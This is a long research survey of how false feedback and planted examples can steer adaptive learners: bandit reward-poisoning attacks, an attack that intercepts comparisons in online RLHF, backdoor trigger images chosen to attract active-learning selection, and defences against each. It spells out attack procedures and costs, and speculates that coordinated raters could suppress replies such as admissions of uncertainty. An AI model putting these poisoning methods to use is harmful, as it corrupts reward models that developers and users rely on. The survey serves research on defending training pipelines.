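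Adaptive tests also help to separate the two harms of a lie, which are that it adds false data and that it redirects later questions. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered a student who deliberately fails all 30 questions, so that the test keeps offering easier ones, and then goes back and corrects every answer. The corrections remove the false data but leave the redirected questions. At best, this student gains 0.2 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to about 55%. Able students always lose, because a perfect score on easy questions isn't strong evidence of high ability. *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* (1999) tested a similar strategy in simulations and with real examinees, and found that it sometimes raised and sometimes lowered scores.

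So redirecting the questions may achieve little unless the false answers stay in the data. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Market researchers who use adaptive questions to measure consumers' preferences have worried that the adaptivity biases their estimates. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* argues that the analyst can ignore how the questions were chosen if the estimate uses the full likelihood, which is the probability of all the recorded answers under each possible set of preferences. But the model of the answers must also be right. The halving search treats every answer as certainly true, so one lie can permanently exclude the truth.

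### Steering as a planning problem

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, give the general form of the problem. They treat the person who answers as a planner in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which each action affects the situation in which the next one is taken. It has four parts:

- The state is the history so far: every question and answer, plus the question now waiting.
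- The action is the answer, which may be false.
- The transition is whatever the learner does next. It updates its model on the answer, and its selection rule picks another question.
- The reward measures how well the person's own goal is going.

An ordinary rater considers only the current question, while a planner works out where each possible answer would lead and gives the one with the best expected total reward over the coming steps. This is easy in the halving search, where ten yes-or-no answers allow only 1,024 sequences and a dishonest rater could check them all on a laptop. It is much harder when the selection rule involves chance. With 100 possible questions at each step, looking four steps ahead means considering up to 100 million paths for each initial answer, and Peltola and colleagues had to use an approximation.

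The planner in their paper is a helpful teacher who answers falsely so that the learner will learn faster. In one example, a learner has to separate two classes of points by asking for labels, and it always asks about the point it is least certain of. The researchers arranged the data so that this rule doesn't find a good boundary within ten questions. A teacher who switches some of the labels can steer the learner to more representative points, which improve its accuracy more than the wrong labels reduce it.

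Another example uses a bandit with ten options, including two promising clusters. The learner first asks about option 6, which has a 6% chance of a reward, so an honest answer would almost certainly be "no". The planning teacher answers "yes" because this makes the learner more likely to ask next about an option near the better cluster.

Peltola and colleagues then tested larger versions. In one, based on data about 4,898 wines, a learner could request quality labels for up to 100 wines from a pool of 2,000. The teacher looked only one question ahead but knew all the labels in the pool. After about 20 answers, the learner was nearly as accurate as one trained on the whole pool, and clearly more accurate than the same learner given honest labels. Of their tests, this is the most relevant to reward learning because it scored the final model's accuracy.

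Their main simulations used a word search in which the system had to find which of 100 words were relevant to a hidden target by asking about them one at a time. The researchers ran 100 versions of the search, each with 30 questions. The system suggested markedly more relevant words when the answers were planned than when they were honest, and planning three or four steps ahead helped further. The gain was smaller when more of the words were relevant, because honest answers then carried more information. Very poor teaching made learning worse.

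People can do this too, at least when they see what the learner is doing. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) showed 21 participants a curve and asked them to help an algorithm find its highest point. The algorithm picked positions, and participants could report any height they liked for each one. By exaggerating, they could send it towards unexplored parts of the curve. Their average misreport was 19.7 on a scale where 100 was the largest the screen allowed, and they scored significantly higher than the same algorithm with honest answers. Only two participants did worse than that baseline, and one of them had not understood the task.

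The setup of this experiment favored an attacker in two ways. First, the score was the highest point the algorithm had visited on the *true* curve, so a false report did no harm to the score if it led the algorithm to a high point. Someone who wants to corrupt a reward model also needs the final estimate to be wrong. Second, the screen showed the algorithm's current estimate and its uncertainty. In a small pilot without that display, people were much less able to steer the algorithm. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic agents once they understand how a system combines their answers. To steer the questions as well, annotators need to understand how the system chooses what to ask.

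### When the goal is hostile

The mathematics barely changes if the planner wants the learner to fail. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, set up the hostile problem for a learner that receives its training examples one at a time. At each step the attacker may alter the current example, and tries to keep the running total of this cost low:

λ × (how far the learner is from what the attacker wants) + (size of the alteration)

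The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about success relative to effort. The attacker may want to bring the model close to a chosen target, drive it away from a good model, or plant a backdoor. For a dishonest rater, the effort term is naturally 1 for each false answer and 0 for each honest one, so the total effort is the number of false answers.

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' model doesn't know which examples are coming, so they estimate the distribution from the examples so far, plan a few steps ahead, carry out only the first step, and then plan again. The loss from not knowing the true distribution is at most proportional to the error in that estimate. However, the examples arrive at random whatever the attacker does, so an alteration changes the learner but not the next example. Combining the attacker's hostile goal with Peltola and colleagues' model, where the answer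 also affects the next question, gives the full problem of a rater who lies to an adaptive system. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack a selection rule in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, but they alter inputs rather than give false answers.

The helpful teacher in these experiments gives all the answers, but an attacker usually shares the work with honest raters, whose answers can undo the plan. If the attacker makes a bad reply look good to a system that favours promising replies, honest raters will see that reply more often and reject it. If the attacker instead makes a good reply look poor, the system may stop showing it to raters, and then nobody can correct the lie. The false answer in the halving example works in this second way, by preventing any later questions about anything below 0.5.

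Short-sighted planning can also backfire. Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, studied a teacher who must label every question truthfully but may add one further example each time. An ideal teacher always helps the learner. But a teacher who picks the example that rules out the most wrong hypotheses at each step can leave the learner worse off than no teacher, because the examples also change the learner's next questions. An attacker who tells whichever lie does the most immediate damage could make a similar mistake, so the damage from those lies is not a reliable measure of what an attacker who plans ahead could do.

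### Learners that model the rater's intent

If people plan their answers, a learner might do better by taking this into account. Peltola and colleagues built one that assumes the teacher is planning and infers the teacher's goal from the answers. If the teacher looks one question ahead, the learner interprets a "yes" as evidence that the questions likely to follow it are better than those likely to follow a "no", rather than as evidence that the current word is relevant. In the example with option 6, the learner can then use the false "yes" as evidence about the better cluster without inferring that option 6 itself is good.

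Suppose one of two unrelated options is better. An ordinary learner has to try both several times to find out which. A learner that expects its teacher to be a perfect planner can find out by asking a single question about either option, because such a teacher would say "yes" only to the better one.

In the word search, planned answers worked even better with a learner built to expect them. But when the teacher answered honestly, that learner did markedly worse than an ordinary one. Peltola and colleagues therefore built a third learner that estimates from the answers how far the person is planning. It performed about as well as whichever of the other two suited the teacher. Ten students and researchers tested it without knowing which system they were using. Each answered 15 yes-or-no questions to help find each of 20 target words. After 12 questions, participants got significantly better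 results with this learner than with the ordinary one (p < 0.01). The study compared two ways of interpreting answers and did not measure how often people lied.

None of this helps against an attacker who plans ahead, and it may make matters worse. An attacker who wants the learner to settle on the wrong word can give the same answers a helpful teacher would give if that word were right. The learner cannot tell the two apart from one person's answers alone. If it assumes good intentions, it will reach the attacker's target sooner and with more confidence. With the two unrelated options, a single lie would be enough. Answers from other raters, or a few questions whose answers the developer already knows, could reveal the difference.

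Even when people mean well, it is risky for a learner to assume they are teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared "literal" people, who just pursue their goal, with "pedagogic" ones, who act to inform the learner. They proved that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better, and can be worse, than mistaking a teacher for a literal person. It is never better because a teacher does at least as well as a literal person with a learner that expects literal behavior, and a literal person does at least as well with that learner as with one that expects teaching.

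They then used data from 60 people who had demonstrated routes across a grid, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. The literal learner inferred the rules of the grid slightly more accurately than the pedagogic learner, even from people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not significant. This may be partly because people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. Giving the learner a mixture of the two models, which had worked for Peltola and colleagues, made no difference.

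Milli and Dragan's proof requires the person and the learner to want the same outcome. Its first step fails with a hostile rater, who chooses answers to make a literal learner do worse than it would with honest ones. The proof then no longer guarantees that literal interpretation is safer, although literal interpretation at least avoids giving a liar the extra trust meant for a teacher.

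## How cheaply can false feedback capture a system that learns while it asks?

An adaptive system will often stop asking about a good option once an attacker has made it look poor. The strongest formal evidence that this reduces the amount of false feedback an attacker needs comes from bandit algorithms, which gradually settle on the option that looks best. Against standard versions, that amount can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas it grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the learner keeps trying every option equally often. However, the attacker in most of this work can alter any piece of feedback, and a rater who supplies only a small random share of it loses much of the advantage.

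### Driving out the rivals

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers a learner with K options, such as the articles a news site could show. Each option has an average reward, which the learner doesn't know. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an option and receives a noisy reward. The attacker sees the pick and the reward, and can change the reward before it reaches the learner. The attacker wants the learner to pick one mediocre option, the target, almost every time. The attack cost is the total size of the changes, so lowering a reward by 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total.

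One of the algorithms they attacked is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". In round t it gives each option an index:

average reward so far + 3σ√(ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the option and σ measures the noise. The learner picks the option with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for options it knows little about. The bonus shrinks with every try and creeps up over time, so the learner eventually returns to a neglected option.

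The attack works as follows:

1. When the learner picks the target, the attacker does nothing.
2. When the learner picks a rival, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring the rival's average below the target's by a margin Δ₀, plus an allowance for noise.
3. The learner now returns to that rival only when the bonus outweighs the margin. Over T rounds, this happens so rarely that it tries each rival at most 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) ln T times.
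4. The attacker pays only on those tries. Each costs, on average, about the rival's true lead over the target plus the margin and the noise allowance, so the total grows as log T.

If σ and Δ₀ are both 0.1, the limit is about 85 tries per rival in 10,000 rounds and 126 in a million. A hundredfold increase in rounds therefore adds only about half to the attacker's work.

In a two-option simulation by Jun and colleagues, a UCB learner under attack picked the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds. Without the attack, it picked that option 156 times. They also attacked ε-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average but sometimes picks at random, and does so less often over time. It picked the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without the attack.

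Praising the target would also work, but the attacker would have to falsify feedback every time the learner picked it, which is nearly every round. Lying about the other options takes less false feedback, because the learner soon stops picking them. The same reasoning covers any learner with low regret (regret is the total reward a learner loses by not always picking the best option). Once the target looks best, a low-regret learner rarely picks anything else, and the attacker has to lie only when it does. So a learner that is quicker to exploit what it has learned also takes less false feedback to capture.

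Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the total distortion of feedback needed to capture UCB to roughly √(log T). If the attacker knows T, they can simply let the learner try each rival once and push that rival's average more than 3σ√(ln T) below the target's. UCB's exploration bonus cannot close that gap within T rounds, so the learner almost certainly never tries the rival again. A longer version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020), gives an attack that achieves almost the same rate without requiring T. It also covers Thompson sampling, which picks options at random according to its current beliefs about them, and proves that an attacker can do hardly any better against either algorithm. Against ε-greedy, the total distortion has to grow as log T, because random exploration keeps returning to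 the rivals however bad they look.

The √(log T) attack makes very large changes to very few rewards, which a rater usually can't do. With yes-or-no feedback, σ is at most 0.5, so over a million rounds 3σ√(ln T) is at most about 5.6. A false answer can change a result by at most 1. For raters, the number of false answers is a better measure of how much an attack requires than the total size of the changes.

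### Counting the fake records

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measures an attack by the number of fake records it needs. The attacker cannot alter genuine feedback, but can add fake records with permitted values, such as one-star reviews. The attacker waits until the learner has tried a rival to the target option a certain number of times, then adds enough minimum ratings to pull the rival's average below the target's. The number of fake records still grows only as log T, provided that the target's true average is safely above the minimum rating.

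In a test of this attack on ratings of ten films from the MovieLens dataset, with the least popular film as the target, a UCB learner picked the target 99.68% of the time over a million rounds. When the attacker added the same number of fake ratings at random times, the figure was 0.02%. Timing mattered so much probably because late fake ratings have to outweigh all the genuine ratings the learner has already collected for the films it picks most often. A rater who has to answer whatever question comes next can't time false answers this way.

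Zeng, Poon and colleagues' *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies an attacker who can add fake records only before the system goes live. The number needed is still proportional to K log T if the target is well above the bottom of the scale. But if the target is close to the bottom, fake records can't make its rivals look much worse than it does, so the attacker has to praise the target too, and genuine feedback gradually dilutes that praise. The minimum number of fake records then rises to about T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3), and around two-thirds of them praise the target.

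The number of fake records is sublinear in the number of rounds, T, so its share of T shrinks toward zero as T grows, but it can still be large. For ten options, yes-or-no feedback and a million rounds, the main term of the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, or 12% of T. At a billion rounds, the share is 1.4%.

### The same attack on a learner that samples evenly

Suppose the learner instead tries every option equally often. Each rival now comes back T/K times, usually with honest feedback. To bring its average below the target's, the attacker has to cancel its true lead over all of those tries, which costs about

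(rival's lead over the target) × T/K

Doubling the number of rounds therefore doubles the amount of false feedback required. Jun and colleagues' upper bound for ε-greedy grows in the same way if the learner explores in every round.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, studied learners that don't assume each option has a fixed average reward, and whose regret over T rounds grows as T^α for some α between 1/2 and 1. Their attacker reports the worst possible result whenever the learner picks any option other than the target, and leaves the target's results alone. The attacker needs to know α but nothing else about the algorithm. If the target's results always stay a fixed distance above the worst possible, the total change to the feedback grows no faster than T^α. Ma and Zhou prove that no attack that has to work without knowing the algorithm can guarantee slower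 growth in general. If the target's results can be the worst possible, their attack must change the feedback more, by about T^(3/4) in total when α is 1/2.

In one experiment, the better of two options always had a loss of 0 and the other, the attacker's target, always had a loss of 0.5. Each attack changed a loss from 0 to 1, so the total change to the losses equaled the number of false results. The learner was Exp3, a standard algorithm for which α is 1/2. The last column of the table is calculated for an even sampler, where the attacker has to falsify just over half of the better option's T/2 results.

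| Rounds | Share of rounds in which Exp3 picked the target | False results, Exp3 | False results, even sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | about 250 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | about 2,500 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | about 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 | about 250,000 |

This attacker needs fewer false results against the adaptive system than against the even sampler, and the gap widens the longer the system runs, from about a quarter fewer over a thousand rounds to 94% fewer over a million. The two attacks have slightly different outcomes, since the even sampler ends up rating the target higher but keeps trying both options.

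Honest feedback on abandoned options would close much of this gap. Zeng and colleagues note that if such feedback kept arriving at a steady rate, their fake-record attack might need a number of fakes proportional to T. A learner could get this feedback by continuing to try options that look poor, and one of the defences Zuo proposes is similar. But the learner would then keep picking worse options even when nobody is attacking, so its regret would also grow in proportion to T.

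In some problems, an attacker needs a lot of false feedback even when the learner has no defence. In a reward model the options share features, so an attacker can't always lower one score without affecting others. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an exact test for reinforcement learning problems in which the rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features. If some altered set of rewards would make the target behaviour strictly best while leaving the target's own rewards unchanged, then an attack whose total false feedback grows more slowly than T exists against every learner whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If there is no such set, the amount needed grows in proportion to T, even against a standard learner.

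Suppose, for example, that a reply's score is a linear function of its length alone. A medium-length reply then can't outscore both a shorter one and a longer one, whatever the slope. An attacker could make such a system favour the longest replies with little false feedback, but not the medium-length ones.

### An attack on online RLHF

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, bring the same idea to a system that learns from comparisons and decides for itself when to ask for one. The system uses a preference-to-reward interface from *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), which lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm work with comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The algorithm tries out trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and requests a reward for each. The interface first records one trajectory from random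 behaviour as a reference. It also keeps a confidence set, which contains every reward function that fits the answers so far. For each new trajectory, it does the following:

1. If it has already estimated a reward for this trajectory, it returns that estimate.
2. If not, it checks whether all the functions in the confidence set roughly agree on how much better or worse the trajectory is than the reference. If they do, it returns the value from any one of them, without asking anyone.
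3. If they disagree, it has raters compare the trajectory with the reference m times. It turns the average answer into a reward by running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards, and then removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

The attacker intercepts the answers to make the system learn a target policy, a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. They leave the answers unchanged for any trajectory that the target policy could produce. For every other trajectory, they replace the answers with random ones drawn as if its reward were zero. The target policy is then the best available under the false rewards, and the learning algorithm finds a policy that earns nearly as much false reward.

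Yang and colleagues also argue that the learned policy will closely match the target. Their proof assumes that the target's trajectories earn the maximum reward. If those trajectories earn almost nothing, they look little better than the suppressed ones, so the learner has little basis for choosing them. Targets near the bottom of the scale require a lot of false feedback in *Beyond Reward Suppression* for the same reason.

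The attack changes at most about

d² / (ε²α²)

answers, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d measures how many trajectories the interface has to ask about before it can predict the rest, ε is the error the learner will accept, and α is now the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the relevant range. The bound doesn't depend on how long the system goes on running after it has learned its policy. However, the proof simply counts all the comparisons the interface could ask for. The bound would therefore hold even if the attacker had to change every single answer, and it tells us nothing about the share of false answers that the attack needs.

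The experiment used an 11 by 11 grid. An agent started in the centre and took five steps per episode, moving right, up, left or down, or staying put at each step. The average rewards were 0.8 for right, 0.7 for up, 0.5 for staying, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for down. Raters compared single moves with the reference, which was moving down from the centre. The agent learned to go right without an attack, but under attack it learned to go down, the worst of the five moves. The number of trajectories the attacker had to interfere with grew more slowly than the total number of trajectories.

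Yang and colleagues say the attack needs little false feedback because of exploitation. The learner increasingly follows the policy that looks best, and the attacker doesn't need to falsify feedback about that policy. The same mechanism operates in the bandit attacks, but the interface's stored estimates probably matter here too. The grid has only 605 combinations of square and move, and the interface sends no more questions about a combination once it has an estimate for it, so the number of questions would level off even if the agent moved at random forever.

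Four of the five moves are not "down", so the attacker may have to interfere with 80% of the combinations the interface asks about, but not every answer has to change. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters prefer moving right to the reference about 65% of the time, so changing 15% of the answers about right from "better" to "worse" would make it look no better than down. The figure is 12% for up, 7% for staying and 2.5% for left. If the interface asked about all five moves equally often, the attacker would have to change about 7% of all answers.

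An attack on a system that asked about the same combinations in a fixed order would need the same 7%. So the experiment shows that false answers can take over a system that chooses its own comparisons, but it is weak evidence that this choice lets the attack succeed with fewer false answers. A stronger test would run the same attack on a version that picks comparisons at random, with the same total number of answers.

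### A defence with a tiny allowance

No algorithm can cope with an attacker who may change every answer, so Yang and colleagues assume a limit. The attacker can change at most C of the m answers about any one trajectory, and the developer knows C. Their defence replaces the average answer ō, the share of answers that favour the trajectory, with

ō + γ(1 − ō), where γ = C/(C + m)

This raises low averages the most. A low average may be the attacker's work, so the change encourages the learner to keep exploring trajectories that look poor. It doesn't alter the trajectories' ranking by average. If C is large, the system also has to ask more questions, with m rising in proportion to C. Yang and colleagues prove that the learner then finds a nearly optimal policy under the true rewards.

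In the grid test, the defended system under attack chose the best move in 24,429,701 of 25 million cases. The ordinary system with no attack did so in 24,429,805. Both round to 97.72%.

The attacker in this test could do very little. With the paper's settings, its formulas put m at about 8 trillion comparisons per trajectory and C at about 5 million, so the attacker could change roughly six answers in every ten million. The correction γ is equally small. The ordinary system would probably have survived too, but Yang and colleagues do not report testing it against this attack.

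The guarantee holds only if a small share of the answers are false. Asking more questions increases the number of lies it allows, but not the share. The system can probably tolerate a much larger share, because making "right" look worse than even its closest competitor, "up", would require changing about 2% of the answers about moving right. But a developer worried about a contractor who supplies 1% of the answers can't rely on this proof.

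### What one rater could do

The attackers in these papers can intercept everything the learner sees, except for the fake-record attackers, who add their own feedback. Ma and Zhou's two-option test helps show how much this access matters. Suppose a dishonest rater handles only a random share s of the rounds, and always gives the better option the worst possible result and the target the best. The better option's average loss rises from 0 to s, and the target's falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − s). The two averages are equal when s is one-third.

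If the rater answers in less than a third of the rounds, the better option still looks better on average. A low-regret learner will pick it in almost every round in the long run, and a learner that samples both options equally will also rank it first. Adaptive selection doesn't reduce the share of answers this rater needs to control.

Adaptive questioning may not reduce the number of lies an attacker needs. A rater who controls between a third and half of the T rounds has to keep praising the target, and the learner keeps asking about it, so the number of lies grows in proportion to T. Only a rater who controls more than half can succeed just by disparaging the better option. The learner then stops asking about that option, so the number of lies grows more slowly than T. This attack is therefore available to someone who controls most of the answers about the options they want to suppress.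 A coordinated group might manage this, as might a rater who can skip questions until one of those options comes up, because an exploiting learner rarely asks about them. A learner that explores very little could also get stuck after a few early lies.

Most of the bandit results also concern ratings of single options rather than comparisons. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) proposes a dueling bandit algorithm that tolerates a limited number of flipped answers. Di, He and Gu point out that with comparisons, the number of lies equals their total size.

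A bandit algorithm only has to find a good option, so it doesn't need accurate estimates for options it won't pick. But a team training a reward model usually wants accurate scores for many kinds of reply, including poor ones. If the team selects comparisons by uncertainty, it will tend to return to an option with few answers, which gives honest raters a chance to correct the false feedback. These attacks need little false feedback because bandit algorithms exploit, meaning they favor the options that look best so far, and a system can choose comparisons adaptively without exploiting much.

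Selection rules such as double Thompson sampling introduce some exploitation into language model training, as does online RLHF, where the model learns to stop writing replies that score poorly. If dishonest raters supplied most of the early judgments of one kind of reply, such as admissions of uncertainty, the model might stop producing it before honest raters could restore its score. None of these papers tests this on a language model.

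## Do experiments show that adaptive selection suffers more from bad labels than random selection?

Adaptive selection sometimes suffers more from bad labels than random selection does, depending on where the bad labels fall. When mistakes are spread across the data, adaptive selection usually keeps at least part of its advantage. It can do much worse when unreliable labels cluster on one kind of example, or when an attacker can add examples that the selection rule is likely to pick.

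A literature search found no experiment that put the same dishonest raters into an adaptive system and a random one and compared the resulting language-model rewards. The closest studies compare the efficiency of the two kinds of selection. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that pairing options as in a Swiss chess tournament, with a preference for informative pairs, worked best when answers were scarce. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested an adaptive rule against random selection in online DPO with equal budgets and found that random selection was a strong baseline.

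Most of the evidence about bad labels therefore comes from active learning for classification, in which a model chooses the examples that people label. A comparison is also a yes-or-no label, but for a pair of options, and a near-tie corresponds to an example near the boundary between two classes.

### Exposure and location

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested two reasons why bad labels might do more harm under uncertainty-based selection. The first is exposure. The rule selects hard cases, which people get wrong more often, so the system collects more wrong labels. The second is location, since a wrong label near the boundary might do more harm than one elsewhere. A second opinion on hard cases can reduce exposure, but a location effect would be a problem with the selection rule itself.

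The experiment used three public datasets with yes-or-no labels, covering 569 tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 telescope events. Each run trained a logistic regression model on 20 correct labels, then added five labels at a time until it had 120. One version chose the new examples at random, and the other chose the five whose predicted probabilities were nearest 50%. Uy ran both versions 100 times on each dataset. Each pair of runs had the same starting labels and the same errors in the pool, so the two runs differed only in which examples they selected.

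Uniform noise gave every label the same chance of being wrong. Difficulty-dependent noise made hard cases wrong more often. A separate model, trained on the correct labels, gave each example a difficulty d between 0 (a clear case) and 1 (a coin toss), and then

chance of a wrong label = ρ + γ × (d − average d)

where ρ is the overall error rate and γ is small enough to keep every chance below 45%. If the average difficulty is 0.25 and ρ is 10%, for example, a clear case is wrong 1% of the time and a coin toss 37% of the time.

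Uy's main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, taken over the whole run. The table shows how much higher uncertainty-based selection scored than random selection, and how the label errors affected the results.

| Dataset | Lead with correct labels | Did difficulty-dependent noise cut the lead more than uniform noise? | Did the location of errors add harm? |
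|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 1.77 points | Yes, by 0.84 to 1.26 points at six of eight error rates | No clear effect |
| Banknotes | 1.45 points | No clear difference | No clear effect |
| Telescope events | 1.09 points | No clear difference | No, and it reduced harm at two error rates |

To test whether errors do more damage on hard cases, Uy reran uncertainty-based selection with uniform noise, at a rate that produced about the same share of wrong labels by the end. On the telescope data, at overall error rates of 10% and 15%, accuracy was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher with errors on hard cases than with uniform noise. Uy doesn't identify the reason, but a wrong label may be less misleading on a borderline case than on a clear one, where it contradicts everything around it. The test matched only the average share of errors at the end of a run, so it can't rule out that their location mattered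 earlier.

Even with 30% noise, uncertainty-based selection did at least as well as random selection on every dataset, averaged over a run. Its weakest result was on the tumour data with 30% difficulty-dependent noise, where it finished 0.24 points behind at 120 labels, a gap that chance could easily explain.

However, the result can depend on the measure. On the telescope data with correct labels, uncertainty-based selection improved balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but worsened average precision by 2.2 points. Average precision reflects how well the scores rank the examples. Developers use reward models for their scores, so a test that measures only accuracy could miss some of the damage.

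### Mistakes by real people

Uy simulated the errors, whereas *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used real ones. The researchers hired workers on the freelance site Upwork to sort 3,000 texts from each of three datasets into categories. Nine or ten workers labelled each text and could decline if unsure. The researchers then ran several selection methods on the stored answers. For the simpler methods, they labelled each selected text with the answer of a randomly chosen worker.

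| Dataset | Correct answers, random selection | Correct answers, uncertainty-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

The exposure effect seems to occur with real people, at around five to seven percentage points. Each figure is based on only about 550 to 600 answers, so any one of these gaps could be partly chance, but all three are in the same direction.

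The effect on the final classifier is less clear. On the news data with larger budgets, uncertainty-based selection did poorly, and its difference from random selection was statistically significant. On the complaints data, the paper reports that every method significantly outperformed random selection, but its table of significance tests gives p = 0.47 for uncertainty-based selection.

Asking several workers about the same text raised the share of correct labels to between 72% and 77%, although the system could then label only about four texts per round instead of twenty. This method gave the best results on the film plots. But all ten workers mislabelled the same 89 of the 3,000 news texts, and repeating a question can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. It also couldn't correct a lie if all the raters who saw the question were colluding.

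### When the bad labels cluster

In *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions* (Khosla, Chew and colleagues, 2022), the unreliable labels were all in one recognisable group of examples. In the hardest test, a model learned to read house numbers from a pool in which 80% of the images were randomly labelled copies of pictures of one digit. After ten rounds, the model read 54% of test images correctly with random selection, but only 30% and 38% with two rules that select examples the model is uncertain about.

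Random labels can't be predicted, so the model stays uncertain about those images and keeps selecting them. The rule based on disagreement between models reached only 43% in this test, although such rules are meant to avoid this problem. Rules that also favored varied examples did better than random selection, at 60% to 66%.

This pool was extreme, and other kinds of noise gave mixed results. When the noisy images were plain coloured squares, one uncertainty-based rule did 5 points better than random selection and the other did 18 points worse.

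A group of raters could try to cause the same problem by answering erratically about one topic, so that the system keeps asking about it. But they would need to supply a large share of the answers on that topic, because a few dishonest raters barely weaken a strong preference.

### Why mistakes are a poor guide to lies

Honest mistakes depend mainly on the question, while lies also depend on who is answering. Exposure to lies therefore depends on the share of a dishonest rater's questions that are useful to falsify. None of the noise experiments measures whether adaptive selection raises that share.

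Lies can also all favor the same reply. Suppose 100 raters compare replies A and B, and honest raters would split evenly between them. If 20 raters answer wrongly by accident, their errors roughly cancel and the tally stays near 50–50. If 20 who would have picked B pick A instead, the tally becomes 70–30, even though the error rate is the same.

Uy's design also protects the learner when a liar would do the most damage. The first 20 labels are always correct, whereas in the halving search a lie on the first question excluded the truth. The errors are fixed before the run begins, so they can't be adapted to the learner's questions. No example has more than a 45% chance of a wrong label, so the correct label is always more likely than a wrong one. But a coordinated group could supply most of the answers to one question and none to another.

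Average accuracy may not reveal a targeted attack either. A rater who wants replies that praise one company to score higher could succeed while barely affecting accuracy on everything else. Uy acknowledges that the simulated noise does not represent a worst-case adversary. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* says that work on noisy preference data also typically assumes random corruption, rather than an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt.

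### Learners that face liars

*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) describes the closest experiment with a deliberate liar. Eleven simulated labellers sorted 3,000 images into airplanes and frogs. Ten made mistakes 5% of the time, and the eleventh labelled airplanes as frogs on purpose. With random selection, the model's accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, which is about chance. The paper's active learning method reached 89% with a third of the labels.

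The new method's checks on labels probably made the main difference to this result, rather than its adaptive selection of images. The method chose varied images, but it also checked the model's accuracy on a trusted set, sent suspicious batches to three other labellers, and reduced its confidence in labellers who turned out to be wrong. The baseline did no better even after it had used all 3,000 images, at which point every selection rule would have collected the same ones.

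The baseline's collapse is surprising. If the eleven labellers had shared the work equally, only about 14% of the airplanes would have been mislabelled, which a neural network can usually tolerate. The malicious labeller may have handled much more than an equal share.

*Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) considers a harsher setting in which most labellers were unreliable or lying. Its method, which models the labellers and the data together, did as well as a learner that always received correct labels, even when only a third of the labellers were genuine. It also beat majority voting.

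This is possible because someone who always lies is as informative as someone who always tells the truth, once the system has identified which is which. A rater who lies only about a few chosen topics would be much harder to identify. The comparison with majority voting also concerns how to combine answers, so it doesn't show whether adaptive or random selection is safer.

### Examples planted to attract selection

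In most experiments that directly exploit a selection rule, the attacker adds examples to the pool instead of giving bad labels, and honest people do the labeling. Zhi and colleagues planted images that contained a hidden trigger and were hard for the current model to classify. In one test on a standard set of small photographs, the planted images made up 0.5% of the pool, and the learner could request labels for 10% of the pool.

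| | Random selection | Uncertainty-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Planted images selected | 9% | 89% |
| Success of the trigger afterwards | 16% | 44% |

In other tests, the attack succeeded up to 94% of the time, with planted images making up no more than 1% of the pool. When the researchers forced every planted image into the first training round of the test above, the trigger worked 46% of the time, about as often as with uncertainty-based selection. The selection rule therefore seems to have helped the attacker mainly by letting in more planted images, which is a form of exposure.

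This attack requires access to the target model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images using a different model, the learner selected them no more often than random selection would. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021), the attacker knew only the public network that turned images or sounds into features, not the classifier on top of it or the selection rule. The learner still selected 83% to 100% of the planted examples, compared with 1% to 13% expected at random. On one image dataset, accuracy fell from 86% to 35% with a one-layer classifier, but only from 84% to 70% with two layers.

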